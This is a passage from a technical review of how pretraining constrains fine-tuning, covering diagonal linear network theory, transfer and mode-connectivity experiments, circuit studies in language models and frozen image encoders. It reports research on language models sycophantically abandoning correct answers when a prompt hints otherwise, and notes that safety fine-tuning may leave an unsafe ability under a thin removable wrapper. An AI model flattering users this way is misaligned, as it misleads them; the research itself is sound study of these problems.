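Everything the network inherits is therefore in the sizes of its first-layer weights. Their effect is easiest to see if only the output weights move, starting from zero. Among all the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent then reaches the one that moves the output weights least. Since $v_d = \beta_d / w_d$ and $w_d^2 = |\beta_{PT,d}|$, that is the solution with the smallest value of

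$$\sum_d \frac{\beta_d^2}{|\beta_{PT,d}|}$$

Nobody wrote this penalty into the loss function. It is lowest for the inputs that pretraining used most.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose that features A and B always occur together in the fine-tuning data, and that the correct output is 1 whenever they do. Any two coefficients that sum to 1 fit perfectly. Pretraining gave A a strength of 1 and B a strength of 0.01. Fine-tuning therefore minimises

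$$\frac{a^2}{1} + \frac{b^2}{0.01} \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + b = 1$$

The penalty is smallest when $a$ and $b$ are in the same ratio as the pretrained strengths, so A gets 0.990 and B gets 0.010. Without the inheritance, the penalty would be $a^2 + b^2$, and each would get 0.5. The two networks make the same predictions on all the fine-tuning data, but they differ on an input that contains only B, where the network with inherited features outputs 0.01 and the other outputs 0.5.

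Adding one training example that contains B alone, with a correct output of 1, forces B's contribution to the output to be 1 and A's to be 0, whatever the pretrained strengths were. The pretrained strengths had therefore only biased what the system learned, and a single informative example removed that bias. They would have limited what it could learn if B's strength had been exactly zero and the first layer could not change, because no output weight could then have given B any influence.

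However, the network learns the new example slowly. With the first layer fixed and a step size of 0.1, the remaining error halves about every 700 steps. If both strengths had been 1, it would halve about every 18 steps. A developer who stopped after 100 steps would find the network still relying almost entirely on A and might conclude that it could not learn B.

### Four regimes and a trade-off

When both layers train, the penalty has a more complicated form. Anguita and colleagues prove that fine-tuning arrives at the solution with the smallest total of

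$$q_k(\beta) = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{4}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 + \frac{4\beta^2}{k}} + \frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{k}}\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

where each input has its own value of $k$:

$$\sqrt{k_d} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\beta_{PT,d}/c)^2}\right) + \gamma^2$$

Before pretraining, the weights have overall size $c$, and $\lambda$ compares the sizes of the layers. The value of $\lambda$ is between −1 and 1, and is negative if the first layer started out smaller than the output layer. For coefficients much smaller than $\sqrt{k}$, the penalty $q_k$ is close to $\beta^2 / (2\sqrt{k})$, so it grows with the square of the coefficient. For coefficients much larger than $\sqrt{k}$, it grows almost in proportion to the coefficient.

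That difference separates lazy from rich learning in this model. A squared penalty favours spreading influence over many inputs, because two coefficients of 0.5 incur half the penalty of one coefficient of 1. Spreading doesn't reduce a proportional penalty, so it favours a solution that needs only one input over one that needs two. Anguita and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the ℓ-order, which is 2 for a squared penalty and 1 for a proportional one. A second quantity, pretraining dependence, measures how the penalty responds to pretrained strength. At −1, doubling an input's pretrained strength halves its penalty, and at 0 the strength has no effect. Combining the two quantities gives four regimes.

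| Regime | Penalty on each input | What fine-tuning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | $\beta^2 / \lvert\beta_{PT}\rvert$ | Many inputs, weighted by pretrained strength |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | $\beta^2$ | Many inputs, weighted equally |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | $\lvert\beta\rvert$ | Few inputs, whether pretraining used them or not |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between the others | Few inputs, preferably ones that pretraining used |

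A network can be lazy and still be unaffected by its pretraining if its output weights are large when fine-tuning starts. Most of the learning then happens in the first-layer weights, each of which changes at a rate set by its output weight. Because the output weights are all the same size, every input is equally easy to learn and the pretrained differences have no effect. These differences also have no effect if the weights are very large before pretraining.

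No setting gives full dependence on pretraining together with full feature learning. Writing PD for pretraining dependence and $\ell$ for the ℓ-order, Anguita and colleagues show that

$$\text{PD} = -\frac{h(\ell - 1)}{2}$$

where $h$, the percentage by which $k$ rises when pretrained strength rises by 1%, is always at least 0 and below 2. If $\ell$ is 1, PD must be 0. PD can approach −1 only if $\ell$ approaches 2, which is the lazy end. Lippl and Lindsey had found a stricter version, which they call a conservation law. With extremely small initial weights, the ℓ-order and the dependence always add up to exactly 1. Anguita and colleagues allow other initial weights, and the sum can then be anything from 1 to 2.

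Another small example quantifies the trade-off. Pretraining gave features P and Q a strength of 1 and feature R a strength of 0.01. One training example contains P and R, another contains Q and R, and the correct output is 1 for both. The network can use P and Q, which are already strong, or R alone, which is simpler but starts out much weaker. The table applies the formula above with a tiny $c$ and $\gamma = 0$.

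| $\lambda$ | P and Q, each | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| −0.9 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| −0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.999 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

As the first layer gets smaller relative to the output layer, fine-tuning shifts from using the inherited features to learning the simpler solution. The network learned the same thing in pretraining in every case, so the strength of the inherited bias depends on how the weights encode what the network learned, as well as on what it learned.

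Rich learning would not have helped in the example of A and B. With the same tiny $c$ and zero $\gamma$, the formula gives 0.990 and 0.010 for every value of $\lambda$ above −1. A and B are interchangeable in that data, so a preference for simple solutions favors neither, and the pretrained ratio determines how much the network relies on each. If two features always vary together in the fine-tuning data, making them easier to change may not affect which one the network relies on. Resizing the output layer can change this, and so can adding an example in which the two features differ.

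Whether the bias is useful depends on the new task. In simulations of networks with 5,000 inputs, of which pretraining used about a tenth, Anguita and colleagues found that the lazy, dependent regime needed the least data when the new task used the same inputs as the old one. The rich, dependent regime did best when the new task needed only some of the pretrained inputs, and the regime closest to rich and independent did best when the tasks shared no inputs. $\lambda$ made less difference when the pretraining data was too limited to recover the first task's coefficients, because the network had learned little worth reusing.

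### Nested feature selection and tests on image networks

Lippl and Lindsey call fine-tuning that picks out a few of the pretrained features "nested feature selection". They found it in networks with 1,000 inputs, 40 of which mattered for the first task and some subset of those for the second. With ordinary fine-tuning, diagonal linear networks learned hardly any faster when the second task needed fewer of the 40. When Lippl and Lindsey multiplied all the weights by a factor below 1 between pretraining and fine-tuning, the networks did benefit from a smaller subset, and they still used pretrained inputs more readily than new ones.

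Lippl and Lindsey also studied networks with a layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. These networks selected a subset of pretrained features without any rescaling. Lippl and Lindsey say they saw this before they derived the penalty that explains it, so it is weaker support for the theory than their other experiments. ReLU networks also benefited from pretrained features that only resembled the ones the new task needed. A diagonal linear network can't do that, because each of its inputs either is a feature the task needs or isn't.

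Both teams then tried a real image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They pretrained it on 98 classes and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. Anguita and colleagues repeated this over 50 random choices of the two classes, according to their main text, although their appendix gives 30 random seeds per plot. To imitate a negative $\lambda$, they multiplied the initial weights of the first layer and the first three of the network's four stages by a constant. Constants below 1 improved accuracy on new pictures of the two classes. The individual constants did not always rank in a consistent order, but those differences were not statistically significant.

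Results in the other settings mostly matched the theory's predictions. Starting pretraining with larger weights throughout the network made fine-tuning worse, and shrinking the final layer's weights after pretraining helped when the number of fine-tuning examples was intermediate. Smaller initial weights in the early layers still helped when the team pretrained on 60 classes and fine-tuned on 40, switched to the optimiser Adam, or fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers. A small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learned arithmetic with remainders also generally did better with smaller initial weights in its first layer.

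Both teams measured how many dimensions the network's representation occupied before and after fine-tuning, and how many of those dimensions were shared, because accuracy alone does not show that fine-tuning selected inherited features. Nested feature selection should leave fewer dimensions, nearly all of them inherited. Anguita and colleagues found this pattern in the final layer of ResNet-18, but Lippl and Lindsey found it only after they had shrunk the weights.

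Lippl and Lindsey's intervention is the cleaner test of the two. Anguita and colleagues changed the early layers before pretraining, which may also have changed the features the network learned, so some of their gain could come from better features rather than more freedom to adapt them. Lippl and Lindsey rescaled the weights after pretraining, and ResNet-18 still improved. But both shrinking and enlarging the weights made a Vision Transformer, another kind of image network, less accurate. Its representation had already shown signs of nested feature selection before rescaling. Shrinking the weights is therefore not a general way to reduce pretraining's influence on fine-tuning, and the theory cannot predict which architectures need it.

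ResNets also differ from the model in using batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity to a standard size and so cancels most of the direct effect of multiplying the preceding weights by a constant. The multiplication still affects the speed of learning, because an update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more. This fits the idea that smaller weights make learning richer, but a different learning rate might have produced some of the same gains.

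The diagonal linear model leaves out much of what makes real networks hard to understand. Its paths never mix, so it can select and strengthen inputs but can't combine two of them into a new feature. The proof assumes squared loss, very small steps and training that continues until the error is zero. Resetting the output to zero also removes a bias. Anguita and colleagues explain that without this step, the network would favour coefficients with the same sign as in pretraining. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually keep its output layer, so it starts with all its old behaviour instead of a zero output. The diagonal linear model does establish that pretraining can steer fine-tuning strongly without ruling anything out, and that this effect can range from complete to none in the same architecture.

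### Is fine-tuning a language model lazy?

If fine-tuning leaves a language model's kernel almost unchanged, the pretrained model's kernel largely determines what the model can learn quickly during fine-tuning. The evidence so far is mixed on whether the kernel stays this stable. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models fine-tuned with prompts behaved as if they had a fixed kernel, but only under certain conditions on the prompts and the scale of training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains lazy learning, in which the kernel barely changes, by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. This is stronger evidence that developers can make fine-tuning lazy than that fine-tuning is normally lazy.

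*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) measured the kernel during fine-tuning without assuming it stays constant. The kernel's overall size changed, but its direction stayed nearly the same. The cosine similarity between the old and new kernels, which is 1 when their directions match exactly, stayed above 0.99. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly amplifies feature directions the model already has.

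The similarity can be that high even when fine-tuning has greatly changed a weak direction. Suppose a kernel has a strength of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and fine-tuning raises the weaker one to 10. The network now learns ten times as fast in that direction, yet the cosine similarity between the kernels before and after fine-tuning is 0.996. The features that matter for a rare but important behaviour could well be among the weak ones.

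The kind of training seems to matter as well. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) computed the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model, on 256 samples. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the kernel, while supervised fine-tuning changed it much more. The model's internal representations also shifted less under reinforcement learning.

*Fruit of Preterition* goes further and suggests that fine-tuning can only change the strengths of the kernel's existing directions, because the directions turn about 10,000 times more slowly than their strengths change. The notes present that ratio as an observation rather than a theorem and give no experiment for it. The supervised result for Qwen also makes it doubtful as a rule for all fine-tuning. Even if the rule held, a model could still learn a direction with some initial strength, as happened with feature B, given enough steps and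 examples that require it. But fine-tuning runs are short compared with pretraining, and a direction a hundred times weaker than the rest may need far more steps than developers give it.

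## Whether fine-tuning changes a model's mechanism or only its behaviour

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens features that a network already has, a fine-tuned model could behave very differently from its pretrained version and still use much the same mechanism. Researchers first studied this in image networks by copying layers from one network to another and comparing accuracy. Accuracy doesn't reveal which features a network uses, so later experiments altered the inputs or switched off parts of the network.

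### Early transfer experiments on image networks

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the categories. The first two layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and blobs of colour, transferred almost perfectly, but copying more layers lowered accuracy.

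Part of that loss came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during the original training. Accuracy also fell when the team copied and froze three to six layers and retrained the rest on the *same* categories, because the new upper layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. When the team copied six or seven layers, the bigger problem was that the features had become specific to the old categories.

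Letting the copied layers train removed the loss in accuracy and made the networks 1.6% more accurate on average than networks trained only on the target categories. Networks that trained for equally long without seeing the other categories did not improve in this way. Pretraining therefore still affected the result after 450,000 steps in which every weight could change.

With enough data and training time, though, a network may not need pretraining to reach the same score. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to find objects in photographs, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. After 180,000 steps, the pretrained network scored 40.3 on the standard precision measure and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, they were about equal, at 41.1 and 41.3. The network trained from scratch also caught up with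 only 10,000 training images, but with 1,000 it scored 3.5, compared with 9.9 for the pretrained network.

Models with equal scores can have learned different solutions. *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation* (2019) also reports that networks trained from scratch can catch up with pretrained ones, in this case at locating the parts of a horse's body. Given enough data, they matched the pretrained networks on horses like those in the training set, but never on unfamiliar horses, even with six times as much training.

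In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang fine-tuned several copies of one network pretrained on ImageNet, using chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and sketches. Two copies fine-tuned on the same data made similar mistakes and ended up with similar weights. Averaging their weights gave a network that performed well, so the copies were in the same low-loss region, or "basin". Networks trained from scratch ended up in separate basins, even when they started from identical random weights.

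Pretraining can help even when the network reuses no visual features. Neyshabur and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the target images, which made learned shape and texture detectors useless, and pretrained networks still trained faster than randomly initialized ones. They attribute the speedup to low-level statistics of the pixel values. A benefit from pretraining is therefore weak evidence that the finished network relies on any particular inherited feature.

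Fine-tuning also changed the representations more than the shared basin might suggest. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the first layer of a network fine-tuned on X-rays scored 0.62 against the pretrained original, and the last group of layers scored 0.05. It was unclear whether a network that stays in the pretrained model's basin also keeps its mechanism.

### Mechanistic similarity and linear connectivity

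Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call two networks mechanistically similar if they ignore the same changes to the input. To test this, an experimenter changes one attribute of an image, such as its background, and leaves the others alone. The network is invariant to the change if its average loss does not rise. Writing $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$ for the set of changes that a network with weights $\theta$ ignores, two networks are mechanistically similar when

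$$\mathcal{I}(\theta_1) = \mathcal{I}(\theta_2)$$

One way to define a model's mechanism is by which changes to the input don't affect its output. Changing the background from grass to sand, for example, affects a classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows but not one that relies on their shape. This definition depends on which changes the experimenter tries, and it covers only part of a mechanism, because two networks could be unaffected by the same changes and still compute their answers with completely different components.

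To relate this to basins, Lubana and colleagues mix the weights of two networks in varying proportions:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss along the straight path between their weights never rises above the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. If it does, there is a barrier between them. A barrier can arise merely from the order of the units, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, moves the network to another point in weight space without changing its function. The team therefore also tested the path after reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible.

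"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if the loss still rises along the straight path between their weights after their neurons are reordered to match. The paper proves a version of this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and supports it with experiments on larger ones. Only straight paths are informative, because curved low-loss paths were easy to find between networks that relied on quite different attributes.

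Linearly connected networks can still use different mechanisms, so the converse of the conjecture is false. In the earlier example, features A and B always occur together, and any coefficients that sum to 1 fit the data. A network that adds up weighted inputs could use only A, with coefficients (1, 0), or only B, with (0, 1). Every weighted average of these coefficients also sums to 1 and fits the data, so the two networks are linearly connected although they use different features. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions. The absence of a barrier in the experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues is therefore consistent with an unchanged mechanism but does not prove that the mechanism is unchanged.

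### Fine-tuning a network that relies on an artificial cue

For their main test, Lubana and colleagues gave image networks an easily learned shortcut. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and added a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position indicated the correct class. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 pictures, most of them with the box, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without the box.

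They tested the fine-tuned networks on four kinds of picture. Some had no box, some had a box in the position for their class, and some had one in a random position. In the fourth kind, the box indicated the correct answer but the picture came from a random class. A network that ignores the box should do equally well on the first three kinds and score about 10% on the fourth, which is chance. The table gives accuracy when 90% of the pretraining pictures had the box.

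| Training | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |
| From scratch on the clean pictures | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

After fine-tuning with small steps, the network could recognise objects in clean pictures, but it based its answer on the box whenever there was one. A developer who tested it only on clean pictures would not have noticed this.

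The fine-tuning data help explain why the shortcut survived. None of the clean pictures contained a box, so the box detector never caused an error that gradient descent could correct. Training on pictures with boxes in misleading positions would have penalised the detector directly, but none of the methods compared did this. The result therefore clearly shows retention but gives little reason to suspect lock-in, especially since larger steps alone weakened the network's reliance on the box.

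### Changing the mechanism deliberately

Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, forces the network away from its old mechanism. It minimises three terms together:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{barrier}} + \frac{1}{K} L_{\text{invariance}}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on the clean pictures. For $L_{\text{barrier}}$, the training program mixes the current weights with the pretrained ones, usually in roughly equal parts, and measures the mixture's loss on pictures with the box. The term is smallest when that loss is 1, so training moves the network to a place where a barrier separates it from its pretrained version. For $L_{\text{invariance}}$, the program averages the network's internal representation of each class, once over pictures with the box and once over clean pictures, and penalises the difference.

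The barrier term alone is not enough, because a network can create a barrier by treating the cue as evidence against the class it indicates. This happened with some pictures whose cue was an attached photograph of clothing, where adding the cue lowered accuracy to about 20%. The invariance term steers training towards ignoring the cue instead.

On CIFAR-10, the full method cut accuracy on random pictures from 90.7% to 13.1% and slightly improved accuracy on clean ones. But the comparison favours the new method, which trains on pictures with boxes as well as clean ones. With the invariance term but no barrier term, accuracy on random pictures was still only 20.5%, so most of the gain on CIFAR-10 did not require a barrier. The barrier mattered more on CIFAR-100, where adding it cut accuracy on random pictures from 82.2% to 46.0%, though the network still relied heavily on the cue.

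Ordinary fine-tuning could also change the mechanism if its steps were large. In a separate experiment, networks fine-tuned with large steps on clean pictures (those without boxes) stopped relying on the box, and a barrier appeared between them and their pretrained versions. With only 2,500 clean pictures, large steps still removed the reliance but often left accuracy on clean pictures poor. Large steps damage useful pretrained features along with the shortcut, so the network needs almost as much data as one trained from scratch, which reached only 47.5% accuracy.

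When every pretraining picture had the box, fine-tuning changed the mechanism even with small steps. Those networks had learned to use only the box, so they had to learn a new mechanism for pictures without it.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of a network that fine-tuning changes. They trained a small Transformer on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, the letter to count was "a" in almost all the counting examples and "b" in only 0.1% of them. They then fine-tuned the network to count "b", using strings that always contained one more "b" than "a".

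The network apparently kept counting "a" and added one instead of learning to count "b", since it did well only on strings where this gave the right answer. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 chosen neurons, it could count "a" again and got worse at the new task. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

They also retrained the fine-tuned networks on the original task. If "b" had been common in pretraining, the networks recovered their ability to count "a" within 100 to 1,000 steps. If "b" had been rare, which is where the evidence for a wrapper was strongest, recovery took about 3,000 steps, a fairly modest advantage over the 4,500 needed by networks that had never learned to count "a".

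Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then retrained them to include twists again. With one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps of retraining. In a model whose pretraining data had no twists, it rose from 12% to only 31% in the same number of steps. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the samples were probably very small. Still, if an unsafe ability remains underneath a safety wrapper, a developer who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose could remove the wrapper by accident.

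Fine-tuning does not always leave the old mechanism intact and add a wrapper around it. One experiment started from a Transformer whose weights came from a hand-written counting program, which made its attention easy to read. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the model still attended to the letter it had originally counted. Its attention changed only when the learning rate was larger and the data no longer let it succeed by relying on that letter. This agrees with the box experiments, where the old mechanism lasted when the learning rate was small and the data never made it fail.

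### Circuits that language models keep

Transformers move information between words with components called attention heads. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced the circuit that the language model Llama-7B uses to track objects. The model reads a list such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q" and has to complete the sentence "Box F contains the". The team found 72 heads that could do this as well as the full model when the output of every other head was replaced with its average.

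They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. In Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on conversations, the full model was 67% accurate and the 72 heads alone were 65% accurate. Two models fine-tuned on arithmetic both scored 82%, and their 72 heads alone scored 73% and 72%.

In every version, the heads passed along the correct box's position in the text. Copying these heads' activity from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B improved its accuracy, so fine-tuning had refined a circuit that already existed. But the original heads accounted for less than half of the improvement from Llama-7B's 66% to 82%. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original, so fine-tuning on arithmetic had extended the circuit as well as improved it.

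Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well, so fine-tuning probably reused an existing mechanism. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) uses a task that GPT-2 would not have seen in ordinary text. Neuroscientists use the task to study decision-making in animals. Each trial gives the strength of the evidence for leftward and rightward motion and for green and red, along with a cue for whether to judge motion or colour. Lin fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 on written versions of the trials and trained another copy from random weights. The copy trained from random weights needed ten times as many examples to do equally well.

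Lin then switched off the heads one at a time. The fine-tuned network depended most on a few heads in its later layers, while the one trained from scratch depended on heads in its first layer, many of which attended to the numbers. The same architecture learned the same task in different ways depending on its starting weights. Lin only hypothesises that the later heads were doing general language work. Switching them off might have damaged the network's ability to phrase a valid answer rather than its ability to make the decision. The study also covers only one task, and Lin describes many of the findings as qualitative.

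Pretraining can also affect how a network organises a solution. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks on two-part rules, such as one that requires both a singular subject and a singular verb. They searched for a group of weights that handled one part and could be removed without much damage to the other. Pretraining made this separation more consistent in language models.

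### A circuit traced through post-training

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows a circuit through each stage of post-training. The study examined how models switch from a correct multiple-choice answer to a wrong one when the prompt hints at it, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight attention heads caused most of these switches. Resetting those heads to their activity without the hint restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of cases.

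Most base models also abandon correct answers to follow hints when questions are in plain text. They seem less prone to this than aligned models in chat format, but they often cannot answer correctly in that format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints, was enough to produce the behaviour in chat format. Largely the same heads were responsible, so this training had mainly caused an existing mechanism to operate in chat format too.

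The final reinforcement learning stage also increased the effect of hints on the answer in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, the team swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. When the hint was a suggested answer, the swap moved its effect in each version 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise finds that post-training amplifies attention heads that the base model already has.

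Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into aligned models, and the behaviour hardly changed. This rules out those weights as the source of the difference, but the heads could still be receiving different information from other parts of the network.

### When a different mechanism takes over

Whether a changed circuit counts as new can depend on how researchers measure it. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) describes fine-tuning as forming a new circuit, with most of the changed connections in the middle layers and very few in the early ones. It counts only the top 5% of connections by influence, so a connection that rises from just below that threshold to just above it counts as new, even though the network already used it. The enlarged circuits that Prakash and colleagues found might have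 qualified as new by this measure.

A more radical kind of further training gives stronger evidence that a model's mechanism is replaced. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studies two language models that developers had converted into diffusion models. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, while a diffusion model of this kind fills in hidden words and can use the text on both sides. For each task, the paper compares the 1,000 most influential connections before and after the conversion.

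The largest change was on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Only 0.8% of the combined set of connections appeared in both versions of one model, and 3.2% in both versions of the other. Most of the influential computation moved from the middle of the network to the early layers. The first model's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 47.7%, but the circuit comparison covered only puzzles that both versions solved. On a task that required identifying who receives something in a sentence, the overlap was 19% in the first model and 9% in the second, and the computation stayed at about the same depth.

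Low overlap does not by itself show that the mechanism changed. On a year-comparison task, which also needs only the preceding text, the overlap was 29% in one model and 5% in the other. The shift to earlier layers on Countdown is more convincing because it occurred in both models and did not depend on the exact number of connections counted. Even so, the old connections may remain but have less influence. The conversion also changed the training objective, the data and the way the model generates text, so Kong and colleagues cannot tell which of these caused the shift.

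A model may not always have a single circuit for a task that fine-tuning could keep or replace. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently a language model of about a billion parameters reused the same components across examples of a task. Early in pretraining, reuse was between 44% and 67%. Later in the main stage of pretraining, it was at most 26% on all five tasks. If a model handles different examples in different ways, a circuit averaged over hundreds of them may not describe any of them well.

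### Why accuracy, activations and probes leave the question open

Unchanged accuracy does not show that a mechanism is unchanged, because networks with different mechanisms can be equally accurate on the usual test data. In the box experiment, networks fine-tuned with medium steps and those given connectivity-based fine-tuning were almost equally accurate on clean pictures, but only those fine-tuned with medium steps still relied heavily on the box. A change in accuracy does not show that the mechanism has changed either, since a wrapper of a few neurons can make a network fail at a task it could still do without it.

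Similar activations, like similar kernels, can hide a difference in a weak but important feature. Neyshabur and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, which measures how far two networks represent the same inputs as alike, and strong features dominate the result. Two networks could therefore score as almost identical even if only one could follow the box. Dissimilar activations are ambiguous too, because two networks can both recognise cows by shape but encode shape differently.

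A successful probe shows that a representation contains some information, but the network may not use it. Jain and colleagues could read the number of "a"s from their fine-tuned networks, but they could have done so even if the output no longer depended on that number. A probe can also succeed because of a correlation in the data. If every string has one more "b" than "a", a probe could get the number of "b"s right by using the network's count of "a"s. Jain and colleagues avoided this by probing with strings that did not follow the pattern.

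Interventions give better evidence because they test what the output depends on. Changing the input can show which attributes a model uses, and switching off components can show where it processes them. But an experimenter can only change attributes that someone has thought of, and a real pretraining set may contain many shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Switching off components can also mislead, because a network may still give the right answer without a component it normally relies on if other components compensate. Lepori and colleagues trained their networks without dropout, a common technique that randomly silences units during training, because dropout makes networks more robust to losing components.

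## What a frozen component makes impossible

When a frozen component discards information, no amount of training in the later parts of the system can recover it, because those parts receive only the component's output. This is the only strict limit that inherited structure imposes, whereas a mechanism that survives one kind of fine-tuning may still change under another, with different data or larger steps.

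Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write a vision-language model, meaning a language model that also takes in images, as a chain of functions. In simplified form,

$$\text{answer} = \mathrm{LM}(C(E(x)), q)$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $E$ the image encoder, $C$ the connector (such as the projector in Lee and colleagues' assistant) and LM the language model. If $E(x_1) = E(x_2)$ for two images, $C$ and LM receive the same input both times. They therefore give the same answer, or the same probabilities if the model picks its words at random. This is true for every possible setting of the weights in $C$ and LM.

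### The data-processing inequality

Encoders blur distinctions more often than they erase them. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, covers partial loss as well. Let $S$ be the fact in question, such as which way a dog in a photograph is facing, $Z$ the encoder's output and $Y$ the answer. If the photograph can affect $Y$ only through $Z$, then

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;Z)$$

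The mutual information $I$ between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The answer cannot contain more information about the dog than the encoder's output does.

Suppose a test uses two photographs equally often, and they differ only in whether the dog faces left or right. The direction $S$ then carries one bit of information. If the encoder gives both photographs the same vector $Z$, then $I(S;Z) = 0$, and the system's answer carries no information about the direction. A system that always answers "left" gets one photograph right and the other wrong. A system that answers "left" at random with probability $p$ gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. Training the language model on more photographs of dogs would not change this, though it could raise the score on an ordinary test if most of the dogs in that test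 faced left.

Exact collisions do occur. CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens and ignores the rest. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) used CLIP to score 22,000 pairs of image captions, each made up of a real caption and an altered copy. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of the pairs the alteration came after the cut-off, so the two scores were exactly equal. (A reward model with frozen layers could have the same kind of blind spot.)

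If two vectors differ even slightly, the strict limit no longer applies. A bias may remain, though, because gradient descent is slow to separate inputs with very similar vectors.

### Absent, hard to read or unused

A frozen encoder makes the right answer impossible to learn only if it discards information the answer requires. When a model gives the wrong direction for the dog, the encoder may have discarded the direction, or it may have kept it in a form that the rest of the system cannot easily extract. It is also possible that the direction is easy to extract, but the language model still gives whichever answer its training text made more likely.

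A model that gives the same answer for two different images may still have an encoder that distinguishes them. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions, and many kept their answer when an edit to the image changed the correct one. The encoder could have produced the same output for both images, or the language model could have repeated the well-known answer to a familiar illusion. A classifier trained directly on the encoder's output can rule out the first explanation if it tells the images apart, but a failure is inconclusive because a better classifier might still find the difference.

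### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, made the best-known case that vision-language models inherit blind spots from their encoders. They looked for pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically despite obvious differences. They judged the differences with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs.

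They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, which became the MMVP benchmark. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models the team tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat random guessing. LLaVA-1.5, which has a frozen CLIP encoder, scored 24.7%.

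The team used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine patterns: orientation, the presence of a particular feature, state or condition, count, relative position, colour and appearance, physical structure, written text, and viewpoint. They tested ten CLIP-type models, with roughly 430 million to 5 billion parameters, on matching 15 pairs per pattern with short descriptions. They concluded that larger models and more training data helped only with colour and state. On orientation, for example, no model matched more than 4 of the 15 pairs.

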